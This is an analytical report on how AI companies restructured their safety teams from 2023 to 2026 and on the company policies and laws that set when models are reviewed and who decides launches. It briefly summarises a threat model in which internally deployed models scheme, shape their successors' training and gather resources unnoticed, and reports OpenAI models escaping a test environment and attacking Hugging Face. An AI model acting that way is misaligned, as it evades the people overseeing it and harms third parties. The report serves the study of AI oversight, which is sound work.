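Proving that the danger matters is probably harder for a catastrophic-risk team than for an ethics team. An ethics team could often point to people a product had already harmed, while a catastrophic-risk team usually has to argue about something that has never happened. One former intern told Ali and colleagues that his company wanted concrete evidence that a platform had caused real-life harm before it would accept a change that reduced use. Under that standard, a catastrophic-risk team would be in the same position as Columbia's engineers and would lose almost every argument.

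The findings about launch pressure, career risk and damage from reorganisations are the most likely to apply to safety teams at AI companies, because these problems depend on who controls schedules and pay, and hardly at all on the type of hazard. Brundage and colleagues have already described similar pressure on these teams. Catastrophic-risk staff may be taken more seriously than ethics staff were, since many have the same technical training as the people who build the models.

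## How AI companies have moved their safety teams since 2023

A reorganisation can change who controls a safety team's schedule and pay. From December 2023 to July 2026, OpenAI created, closed or moved part of its safety function at least eight times, or about once every four months. Other AI companies have moved their teams too, but reporters have followed OpenAI most closely, so its record is the fullest.

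### OpenAI from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023. By December the company had given up looking for a successor and was replacing the division with three groups, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023). Safety Systems worked on releasing current models safely, and Preparedness assessed new models for catastrophic risks. Superalignment, which OpenAI had announced that July, looked for ways to control future AI systems more capable than people.

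OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. That amount was fixed, so the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI added computing power. If the total tripled, the share would fall from 20% to less than 7%.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Its leaders, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team within days and said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its research. Leike said that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. He also said that his team had struggled to get computing time.

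Leike knew what his team at OpenAI had asked for and what it got, so his complaint about computing time deserves weight. But a shortage of chips for long-term research doesn't show that the company neglected dangers in the models it was about to release. Lawfare therefore went further than the evidence when it concluded that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously.

More researchers then left OpenAI, including co-founder John Schulman. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated to Fortune (2024) that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen from about 30 to about 16. These figures depend on who is counted as working on AGI safety.

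That same month OpenAI made Lilian Weng, the head of Safety Systems, its vice president of research and safety. Weng left in November, and Johannes Heidecke took over Safety Systems. In September the company created a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. In October it closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, had resigned, saying he wanted to work more independently and publish more freely. The Obsolete Newsletter described the closure as another step away from OpenAI's original mission.

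In August 2025 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, moved about 14 researchers who shaped how the models behave towards users into the post-training team. He said this would bring their work closer to model development. He gave much the same reason for a larger change a year later.

### The merger of safety and research

OpenAI broke up Mission Alignment in February 2026 and moved its seven staff to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The company called this a routine reorganisation and made Achiam its "chief futurist". Mission Alignment had a different job from Superalignment, though some news reports described it as that team's successor. It promoted the company's stated aim that AGI should benefit everyone, so closing it removed less technical safety work than the team's name suggests.

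The merger came in July. Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Heidecke left after the reorganisation, and Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*.

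With Glaese's post, OpenAI was partly returning to an arrangement it had tried before. *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, published by the news site The Next Web, calls the post newly created, but Weng had held the same title for about three months in 2024.

Chen's first reason, given in a memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), was that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder than ever to coordinate. His second, which he gave publicly, was that safety staff needed an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

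The interviews with ethics staff support the second reason, because the staff named late review as one of their main complaints. Glaese's background also helps the company's case, because someone who has led alignment work is more likely to understand a safety objection than an executive from sales.

Critics reply that the merger gives the safety team less leverage. When a safety reviewer and a researcher disagree about a launch, the dispute now goes to Glaese, who is responsible for both of them, and then to Chen, whose division has to produce the next model. Neither has to side with the reviewer. Chen promised safety staff a role in shaping decisions, but that role could be only advisory, and the critics are asking whether safety staff can veto a launch.

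Safety reviewers can get involved earlier without a merger, as Microsoft's security advisers did, though Chen could reply that Microsoft moved its central team into an engineering division once releases sped up. The merger could well make safety work faster and better informed, but it gives reviewers no new protection when their advice is expensive to follow.

### The dispute over Preparedness

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to TNW's summary of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before its initial public offering (IPO). Nobody appeared to have lost their job. Dylan Scandinaro,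 who had joined from Anthropic in February to run the team, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

OpenAI disputed the Financial Times story on 18 August, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW. The spokesperson also said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom the company now called its head of safety.

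In both accounts, senior specialists handle separate subjects. The accounts differ on whether those specialists still form a team, which matters because some dangers span more than one subject. Suppose a model is moderately good at hacking and knows a fair amount about viruses. The cybersecurity lead and the biology lead might each find it acceptable, even though someone could use it to break into a laboratory's computers and then interpret the stolen files. By OpenAI's account, Jain would have to notice this while also running the rest of the safety teams, whereas under the old arrangement one team worked only on catastrophic risk.

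Even so, a central team may file warnings that nobody acts on, and its staff may work far from the people who build the models. TNW notes that many security organisations have moved specialists into engineering teams for this reason and considered the change an improvement. The Preparedness team had not been especially stable either. Aleksander Mądry, its first head, moved to other work in 2024, his successor also left the post, and Scandinaro had run it for about five months.

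The timing made the report more alarming. Weeks before the change, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In early August, OpenAI slowed the development of its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a threshold the company called critical. OpenAI did not say who decided to slow development.

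The slowdown is evidence that OpenAI could still act on a serious finding just after it divided the work. It isn't strong evidence that the new structure works, because the specialists and the thresholds came from the old one. A better test would come a year or two later, with new staff and a threshold written after the change.

### OpenAI since August

Senior people continued to leave OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who left in August after less than a year, and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, who left in July. Achiam also resigned in July. Axios also cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning the most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation.

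At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. Achiam responded that safety researchers should not be free to disclose every technical secret, but that the kind of information mattered a great deal. Unless OpenAI says what the information was, outsiders can't tell whether the company was punishing a leak of trade secrets or a warning about safety.

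David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public on 3 October. He had helped write the company's safety framework and had overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches. In an article for the Atlantic, he wrote that "the time for trial and error is over" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted safeguards closer to those in aviation and nuclear power (Reuters, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. The August slowdown supports that reply in at least one case, but it does not disprove Robinson's complaint, which was about the company's normal pace.

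### Other companies

Google made a similar move two years before OpenAI's merger. In April 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, transferred the responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind to bring them closer to where the company builds its models. On the same day he moved other responsibility staff further from the developers, into Google's central trust and safety team, which was to do more AI testing. These changes drew much less criticism than OpenAI's, perhaps because no well-known safety leader resigned over them.

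Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the staff to the group building generative AI products. It said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. In 2025 it reportedly planned to automate most product risk reviews, which would replace reviewers instead of moving them. That October it cut jobs in the organisation that carried out the reviews and said automation had reduced the need for those jobs.

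Microsoft dissolved its ethics and society team in early 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts. The team had already shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven. In a recording from late 2022 that later reached the press, an executive told the team that top managers were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly, and that more of the team's work would move into product groups. The recording is unusually direct evidence of production pressure. But Microsoft still had a separate office that writes its rules for responsible AI, and in 2024 it reported that more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, over half of them full-time.

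Anthropic's record is less eventful. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 with a public warning about global risks, according to the newsletter Memorandum. In March the company put its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, into the new Anthropic Institute, along with two groups that study AI's effects on society and the economy. The red team had already worked on the policy side under Jack Clark, the co-founder who runs the institute, so it stayed outside the division that trains the models.

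At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, three members of the small safety team had left by January 2026, when its Grok model was facing criticism over sexualised images. In February, former employees told reporters that little of the safety organisation remained. Musk answered that safety was everyone's job and that he did not want a powerless department whose purpose was to reassure outsiders. His objection resembles the theory of symbolic compliance, and a powerless department would be of little use. But without any department, nobody may be obliged to follow up a warning, as happened at Uber's self-driving division.

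Much less is public about Chinese developers. In December 2024, DeepSeek was among 17 Chinese companies that signed voluntary commitments, which included setting up an organisational structure for the safety of their most advanced systems. The commitments don't cover whom safety staff should report to. DeepSeek discloses little about its internal organisation, so it is hard to tell from outside whether it has been stable or has reorganised as often as OpenAI.

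| Team | Lifespan | Reporting line | Company's reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Co-led by the chief scientist, then spread across research | Deeper integration with research |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Closed October 2024 | Led by Brundage, then spread across other teams | None beyond the leader's resignation |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | Led by Achiam, then spread across other teams | Routine reorganisation |
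| OpenAI, Safety Systems | Late 2023 onwards | Under the vice president of research and safety since July 2026 | An earlier and more direct role |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Late 2023 to July 2026, or still running | Its own head, then subject leaders under the head of safety | Streamlining, though OpenAI denies closing it |
| Google, responsible AI teams | Moved April 2024 | Google Research, then Google DeepMind | Closer to where models are built |
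| Meta, Responsible AI | 2019 to November 2023 | Separate team, then mostly the generative AI group | Work would continue across the company |
| Microsoft, ethics and society | Closed early 2023 | Separate team, with some work moving to product groups | More work inside product groups |
| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team | Regrouped March 2026 | Under Clark before and after | To study AI's effects and inform the public |
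| xAI, safety team | Mostly gone by February 2026 | Not public | Safety is everyone's job |

### Which explanation fits

After the July merger, Gizmodo suggested that, on a generous reading, the points at which an AI company needs safety review may keep moving because the industry is immature and companies are still learning how to build their products. The less generous reading is that companies trim safety work to release products faster and justify it afterwards, though Gizmodo noted that there was no direct evidence of this in Heidecke's case. More specific explanations each fit some of the changes better than others.

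Growth explains OpenAI's first change well. The company had become too large for one trust and safety division, so it split the work among three specialised groups. Further growth should have produced larger and more separate teams, but as OpenAI went from under 800 people in late 2023 to several thousand, it moved much of its safety work into research.

Leaders' departures can explain two of the closures. Superalignment ended within days of its leaders' resignations, and AGI Readiness ended when Brundage left. In 2026 the team changes came first. Achiam stayed for five months after Mission Alignment closed, Heidecke left after the merger, and Scandinaro remained at the company after giving up Preparedness. Executives outside safety also left. Business Insider counted 12 executives who had left OpenAI by August 2026, including the heads of revenue and applications, and a source told Axios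 that people saw the departures as an overdue clearing out of weak leaders.

Chen said that faster releases were a reason for the merger. Robinson oversaw safety reports for 12 launches in at most three and a half years, an average of at least one every three and a half months. At that rate, a separate three-week review takes up about a fifth of each cycle. Faster releases can't explain the end of Superalignment, though, because that team did long-term research and did not hold up launches.

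Commercial pressure fits more of the record than any other single explanation. It would account for Leike's struggle to get chips, the executive's remarks at Microsoft, and OpenAI's streamlining before its IPO. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, and the company closed its video app, Sora. But commercial pressure doesn't explain why OpenAI slowed a valuable model in August, shortly before it hoped to sell shares.

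Commercial pressure is also hard to separate from faster releases, since competition is the main reason companies release models so often. Chen may have sincerely wanted safety staff involved earlier because competition had left them too little time at the end of development. If so, competition is the cause of both his reason and the critics' fear.

Learning from experience is the explanation with the least support, though it is presumably the one companies would like outsiders to accept. A company that had learned something could name a hazard that the old arrangement missed and say how the new one would catch it. OpenAI mentioned coordination problems but no particular hazard. The merger also reused a title that OpenAI had tried in 2024, though Weng left so soon that the company may have learned little from the first attempt.

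Woods's theory predicts that a safety team gains rank or resources after an accident. OpenAI's Preparedness team lost its dedicated head within weeks of one, which counts against the theory, although the company did become more cautious about its next model. The timing also doesn't show that OpenAI was reacting to the accident. A company that reorganises its safety staff at random about once every four months has a 30% chance of doing so in the six weeks after any given event.

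### What an organisation chart leaves out

An organisation chart doesn't show whether a team has the resources to do its job. OpenAI's Superalignment team kept its name, leaders and place on the chart while it was short of computing time. By Kokotajlo's count, nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff may have left, a bigger loss than the closure of Mission Alignment, when seven people moved to other teams.

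Few companies publish how many people work on safety. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that everyone focused on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. That suggests a few hundred people, but the number depends heavily on who is counted. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests could be classed as a safety researcher or a product developer, and merging safety and product teams makes it easier for a company to use either label.

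Press coverage also distorts the comparison between companies. OpenAI's staff talk to reporters more than DeepSeek's do, and a team that closes with a famous resignation gets more attention than one that gradually loses its staff. Reporters can get even the basic history wrong. CTech described AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment as predecessors of Preparedness, although OpenAI set up Preparedness months before it created Mission Alignment.

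### How to tell integration from weakening

A change in how often safety staff delay launches is hard to interpret. Suppose they delayed three of the ten launches before a merger and one of the ten after it. They may have fixed problems earlier, as Chen hopes, or lost more arguments, as the critics fear. With so few launches, the drop could also easily be chance. Other records would better distinguish between the first two explanations.

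| What to record | If integration is working | If safety review is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| When reviewers first see a model | Before training begins | No earlier than before |
| Changes to training that reviewers asked for and got | More | No more, or fewer |
| Launches delayed by a safety objection | Fewer, because problems are already fixed | Fewer, because managers overrule reviewers |
| Serious problems found after release | No more than before | More |
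| Computing time for safety work | Keeps up with the company's growth | Falls behind |

The second row would be the most useful, because reviewers make many more requests than there are launches. A company could record each request, how long it would take to carry out, and who decided. An outsider would learn little from the quick requests, since almost any manager will agree to a patch that takes an afternoon. If research managers accept 90% of requests that take less than a day but only 5% of those that take more than a week, the safety team is well integrated but has almost no power.

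TNW suggests also looking at whether OpenAI announces its next pause itself or someone else discovers it. That would show how open the company is, but it would reveal less about the safety team, because the chief executive could order and announce a pause without listening to any reviewer. To judge the merger, outsiders would need to know the outcome of a case in which Jain's staff wanted to stop and the research managers did not.

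## Written rules on the stage at which AI models are reviewed

OpenAI's merger came with a promise that safety staff would have an earlier role, but such a promise sets no date. A written rule can be more definite by naming a trigger, an event that obliges a company to carry out a review. The trigger can be the start of training, an amount of computing power, a dangerous capability, use by the company's own staff, or release to the public, which is the one lawmakers have mostly chosen.

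### Harm before release

In April 2025, a group led by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argued that reviewing a model at release is too late, because companies will first use their most capable models in their own research (Stix et al.). The internal version of a model may have fewer safeguards than the public one and more access to the company's code and computers.

If this model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, it could influence the training of its successors and gather resources without its developers noticing. A company that automates its research also pulls further ahead of its rivals and has less reason to sell its best model, so a review at release would come late or never.

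Stix and colleagues want companies to test for scheming before staff start using a model, and to give people access only if they need it. They also want companies to give selected staff and government agencies a system card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, before internal use.

In 2025 the argument depended mostly on forecasts, and its proponents acknowledged that outsiders knew very little about how companies used their own models. Since then there has been at least one real case, in 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test that involved no customers. This supports the claim that harm can come before release. It also shows a gap in the remedy, because a review before internal use may not cover the tests a company runs to decide whether to allow that use.

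### What other industries need permission for

The Apollo report looked for precedents in seven other fields. It gave most attention to dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides, because these resemble AI in how fast and how far harm can spread and how hard it is to undo. The rules in these fields commonly involve a risk assessment, disclosure of safety-critical information and limits on access.

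American law puts the first permission at a different point in each field.

| Field | What a developer needs before using the product itself | What it can usually do without that permission |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental aircraft | An FAA certificate for experimental flight, with limits on where the aircraft may fly | Design and build it |
| Research reactors | NRC permission to build, and again to operate | Design it |
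| New drugs | FDA clearance for the first human trial | Laboratory and animal tests |
| New pesticides | A permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for field tests on more than 10 acres of land | Laboratory tests and smaller field tests |
| New chemicals | Notice to the EPA at least 90 days before manufacture | Make small amounts for supervised research |
| Dangerous pathogens | Government registration, and security checks on everyone with access | Nothing that involves possessing a listed organism |

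All of these rules apply before anything is sold, which supports the case for reviewing AI models before internal use. But most of them let a company do a good deal in private without permission, as long as the work stays small and contained. They require permission when the work could expose other people or the environment. The rules for pathogens are stricter because a single escape could be enough to cause harm, so a laboratory needs permission even to store one. The pesticide rules make a similar exception for genetically engineered microbes. Because these can multiply, even a small outdoor test needs EPA approval.

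By this standard, the key point for an AI model is when it stops being contained. A model that answers questions on an isolated computer is contained, like a chemical in a flask, but one that writes and runs code on internet-connected servers is more like a microbe in a field, even if nobody outside the company has used it.

### Triggers in company frameworks

Regulators can count acres and human volunteers. AI companies first tried to count effective compute, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests every three months and each time effective compute grew fourfold. OpenAI's 2023 framework used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for a sixfold one. Under these thresholds alone, a sixteenfold increase would have led OpenAI to test four times, Anthropic twice and Google DeepMind once.

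All three companies later dropped these figures. One likely reason is that much of a model's ability now comes from later training and the tools developers give it, so compute is a poorer guide to what a model can do. The table compares the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 with the 2025 versions of the other two frameworks.

| Trigger | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
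|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No fixed amount | No fixed amount | No fixed amount |
| Dangerous capability | Planned safeguards for each threshold | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development at "Critical" | A response plan when a model reaches a critical capability level |
| Internal use | Published analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Covers important agents used only internally, if they substantially advance what AI can do | Safety case before large-scale internal use, for models that reach certain levels in AI research |
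| Release | Published analysis for a significantly more capable model | Tests before the release of each new frontier model | Safety case before release, for models that reach a critical capability level |
| Calendar | Risk report every three to six months | No fixed interval | No fixed interval |

Most of these triggers depend on someone's judgement. Anthropic's 30-day period, for example, starts when the company determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed publicly. If it determines this two months after staff start using the model, it can publish its analysis a month later and still be on time.

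Anthropic's regular risk reports narrow the gap a little. They must cover any internal model that the company is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Each report must also discuss whether decisions to use such models internally since the last report still seem reasonable. The company can learn from this, but by then staff have been using the model for weeks or months. In practice, Anthropic does more than these deadlines require. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the company's review before internal deployment, and the company had already tried a 24-hour gate for Claude Mythos Preview.

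A company can easily move deadlines it sets for itself. In 2024 Anthropic completed a round of tests under the policy three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing, according to Anthropic (2026). That is a fair reason, since a hurried test can miss abilities that a careful one would find. Frequent review can therefore make testing worse, even when nobody objects to it in principle.

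A larger change came in February 2026. The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The third version separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer commits unconditionally to the recommendations. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

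The argument is coherent, and Anthropic kept some commitments that depend on what its competitors do. But a rule like this weakens when competition is strongest, which is when Woods thought organisations were most likely to cut corners. The policy has also had nine versions in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026. An employee who wanted to use it to stop a project would first have to check which version applied.

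### Anthropic's delays in late 2026

Nine months after dropping the firm commitment to pause, Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation and explained that the delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay.

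This is review at the earliest stage, before there is a model to test, so Anthropic judged its own readiness. It found that it did not yet meet the standard it wanted for the next generation. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), the company moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. The number of fixes suggests that the time was useful, but it would be stronger evidence if Anthropic said how many were serious.

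Anthropic also acted at two later stages. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, and that it paused the general release of new ones so that safety and security measures could keep up.

The last step was a waiting period, which Anthropic calls an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is longer than the one-day gate for Claude Mythos Preview, but it covers less, because staff may use the model for other work in the meantime. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

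The purpose is to stop a new model from immediately speeding up work on the next one. In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling of the rate of progress counts as crossing its threshold for automated AI research if the doubling is plausibly due to such automation. The company appears to be close to that threshold, though the two measurements may not be the same, since the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much.

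### How much time the delays buy

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can continue other research in November and December and use the improved methods when pretraining starts.

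The 14-day wait has a larger effect if the company applies it to every new model. It would then postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They say the effect is modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but both come from the same model of AI progress, so the agreement adds little confidence.

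Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and imagines six more generations of Claude models before they reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one. Amodei defends the six-week delay on the grounds that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month gap.

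Both can be right, because six weeks does little to slow AI down but is a long time for reviewers who previously had a day. A harder problem is that outsiders can't tell how much the delay slowed Anthropic. One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and was moving its computers to later training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders could have answered this if Anthropic had published its schedule before the delay.

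### What the law requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act has the earliest trigger. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that the model will reach it. A company that plans a large training run can know before the run starts that it will exceed that amount. But the company only has to tell officials that the model is coming, and can do so without anyone having reviewed it.

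The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out the details of the review. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the code with American and Chinese rules. Companies that sign the code must have a safety framework in place before they put a model on the market. They also choose "trigger points" for lighter tests along the way, which they can define by training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the underlying duties and show some other way that it does.

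California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model on or before the day they make it available to someone outside the company.

SB 53 is unusual in also dealing directly with internal use. The framework must explain how the company reviews risks when deciding whether to use a model extensively in-house. The company must also send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law lets the company design the review and judge what counts as extensive use, so a company could let 50 researchers use a model for a month and argue that the duty did not yet apply.

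An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare called the outcome a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so it is hard to judge what officials can do in 30 days.

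China has the strictest review requirement at release. Since August 2023, providers of public AI services that could influence opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before launch. Zhang and colleagues point out that these rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, and recommend adding tests for catastrophic risks. The rules cover services offered to the public, so they don't apply to models used only inside a company.

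### One model's dates

A hypothetical company follows Anthropic's policy, including the 14-day wait, and sells its models in California and the EU. It trains a model in early 2027 and releases it on 1 June.

| Date | What happens | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | Managers approve a training run far above the EU threshold | Notice to the European Commission by 15 December |
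| 4 January 2027 | Pretraining starts | No further review |
| 28 February | Training ends | No use in capabilities research until 14 March |
| 1 March | Staff across the company start using the model | A review that the company designs itself, under SB 53 |
| 22 March | The company decides that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones | A published analysis by 21 April |
| 31 March | The quarter ends | A summary of internal risks to California |
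| 2 May | Release is 30 days away | Government access, if the company agrees |
| 1 June | Public release | A published report in California and a completed risk assessment in the EU |

The public gets its first analysis of the model 51 days after staff started using it, and federal officials may get access 11 days after that. Nobody independent has to see the model while it is first working on the company's own systems, unless the company has outside evaluators in-house.

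Amodei's proposed law would change this by requiring a company to assess the risks each time it began training or internal deployment of a new frontier model, so assessments would be due on 4 January and 1 March. With a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, the company could not use the model to help improve its successors until some date between 29 April and 29 May. The government could also block internal use. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over it, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle hard cases.

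### Early or late

In the same timeline, finding a fault later delays release further. Suppose only new pretraining can fix the fault, and that this again takes 55 days. If reviewers find the fault on 1 March, the company can still release a corrected model in late July. If federal testers find it on 2 May, staff will already have used the faulty model for two months, and release moves to late September. A reviewer who spotted the cause in December might have avoided the delay altogether, but would have had only the plan to examine.

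Reviewing a model later gives reviewers more evidence. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 tasks, staff give it 1,000 tasks a day, and monitors catch every case. The chance of having seen the behaviour is about 10% after one day, 75% after 14 days, and above 99% after 60 days. Waiting adds this evidence only if people use the model in the meantime. Otherwise, reviewers learn only what their own tests find.

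Waiting also does more harm once a model is finished than before pretraining. Before pretraining, a company can use its chips for other work, as Anthropic presumably did in November. A finished model loses value as competitors catch up. If it stays at the frontier for six months, a 14-day wait before any use would take up 8% of that time, and a 60-day wait about a third. Customers also go without the model during the wait, which matters more if it is good at finding security flaws or designing drugs.

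These drawbacks are a reason to open access in steps rather than on a single date. Staff could start with ordinary tasks under close monitoring, which produces evidence quickly, while the company delays the uses that would be hardest to reverse, such as training the next model. Anthropic's 14-day rule works roughly this way. It would be stronger if the company decided beforehand which findings would extend the wait, because otherwise the restriction ends on day 15 whatever monitoring has found.

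## Written rules on who decides and who checks the decision

A waiting period gives reviewers time, but somebody still has to decide what happens when it ends. Company policies, contracts and laws specify who decides, some much more clearly than others.

### One launch decision at three companies

Suppose a model may be good enough at hacking to need special safeguards, and a product team wants to release it in three weeks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the decision goes through five steps.

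1. Staff test the model and write a Capabilities Report on what it can do.
2. Staff also write a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each and the risk that remains.
3. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff from across the company, reads both reports. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or recommend stronger safeguards.
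4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive has chosen, makes the decision.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group has less power than its place in this sequence suggests, because in practice it can only advise. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for a year at a time and picks its chair, who has the final word within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group can't "filibuster" a launch. Its main contribution is a record of its reasoning, which OpenAI keeps and employees can ask to have summarized. This record would make it hard for an executive to overrule the group without others in the company finding out.

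The board committee is more independent. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure on terms that kept the committee under the company's non-profit parent and let the committee halt a release. But it learns about a model mostly from the executives whose decisions it reviews.

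In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in California and the European Union and defines severe harm much more broadly than the Preparedness Framework does. The Preparedness Framework covers harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the newer document includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. A model that might help someone kill 200 people would therefore fall under the newer document but could fall outside the Preparedness Framework.

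Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, staff wrote similar reports and sent them to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who approved training and launch decisions. No standing committee advised them. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the two then shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, before a launch. Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026.

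The Trust had no vote on a launch. It influences Anthropic indirectly by electing a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock, as Fortune reported in October 2026.

Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case before the release of some models, but it doesn't name the "appropriate corporate governance bodies" it refers to. Google may have clear internal rules about this, but an outsider can't tell who would make the decision.

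| | OpenAI | Anthropic (May 2025 policy) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares the evidence | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | Staff who write the safety case |
| Recommends | Safety Advisory Group | No standing committee | Not named |
| Decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not named |
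| Can overrule | The board and its safety committee | The board | Not named |

### Who can change the rule

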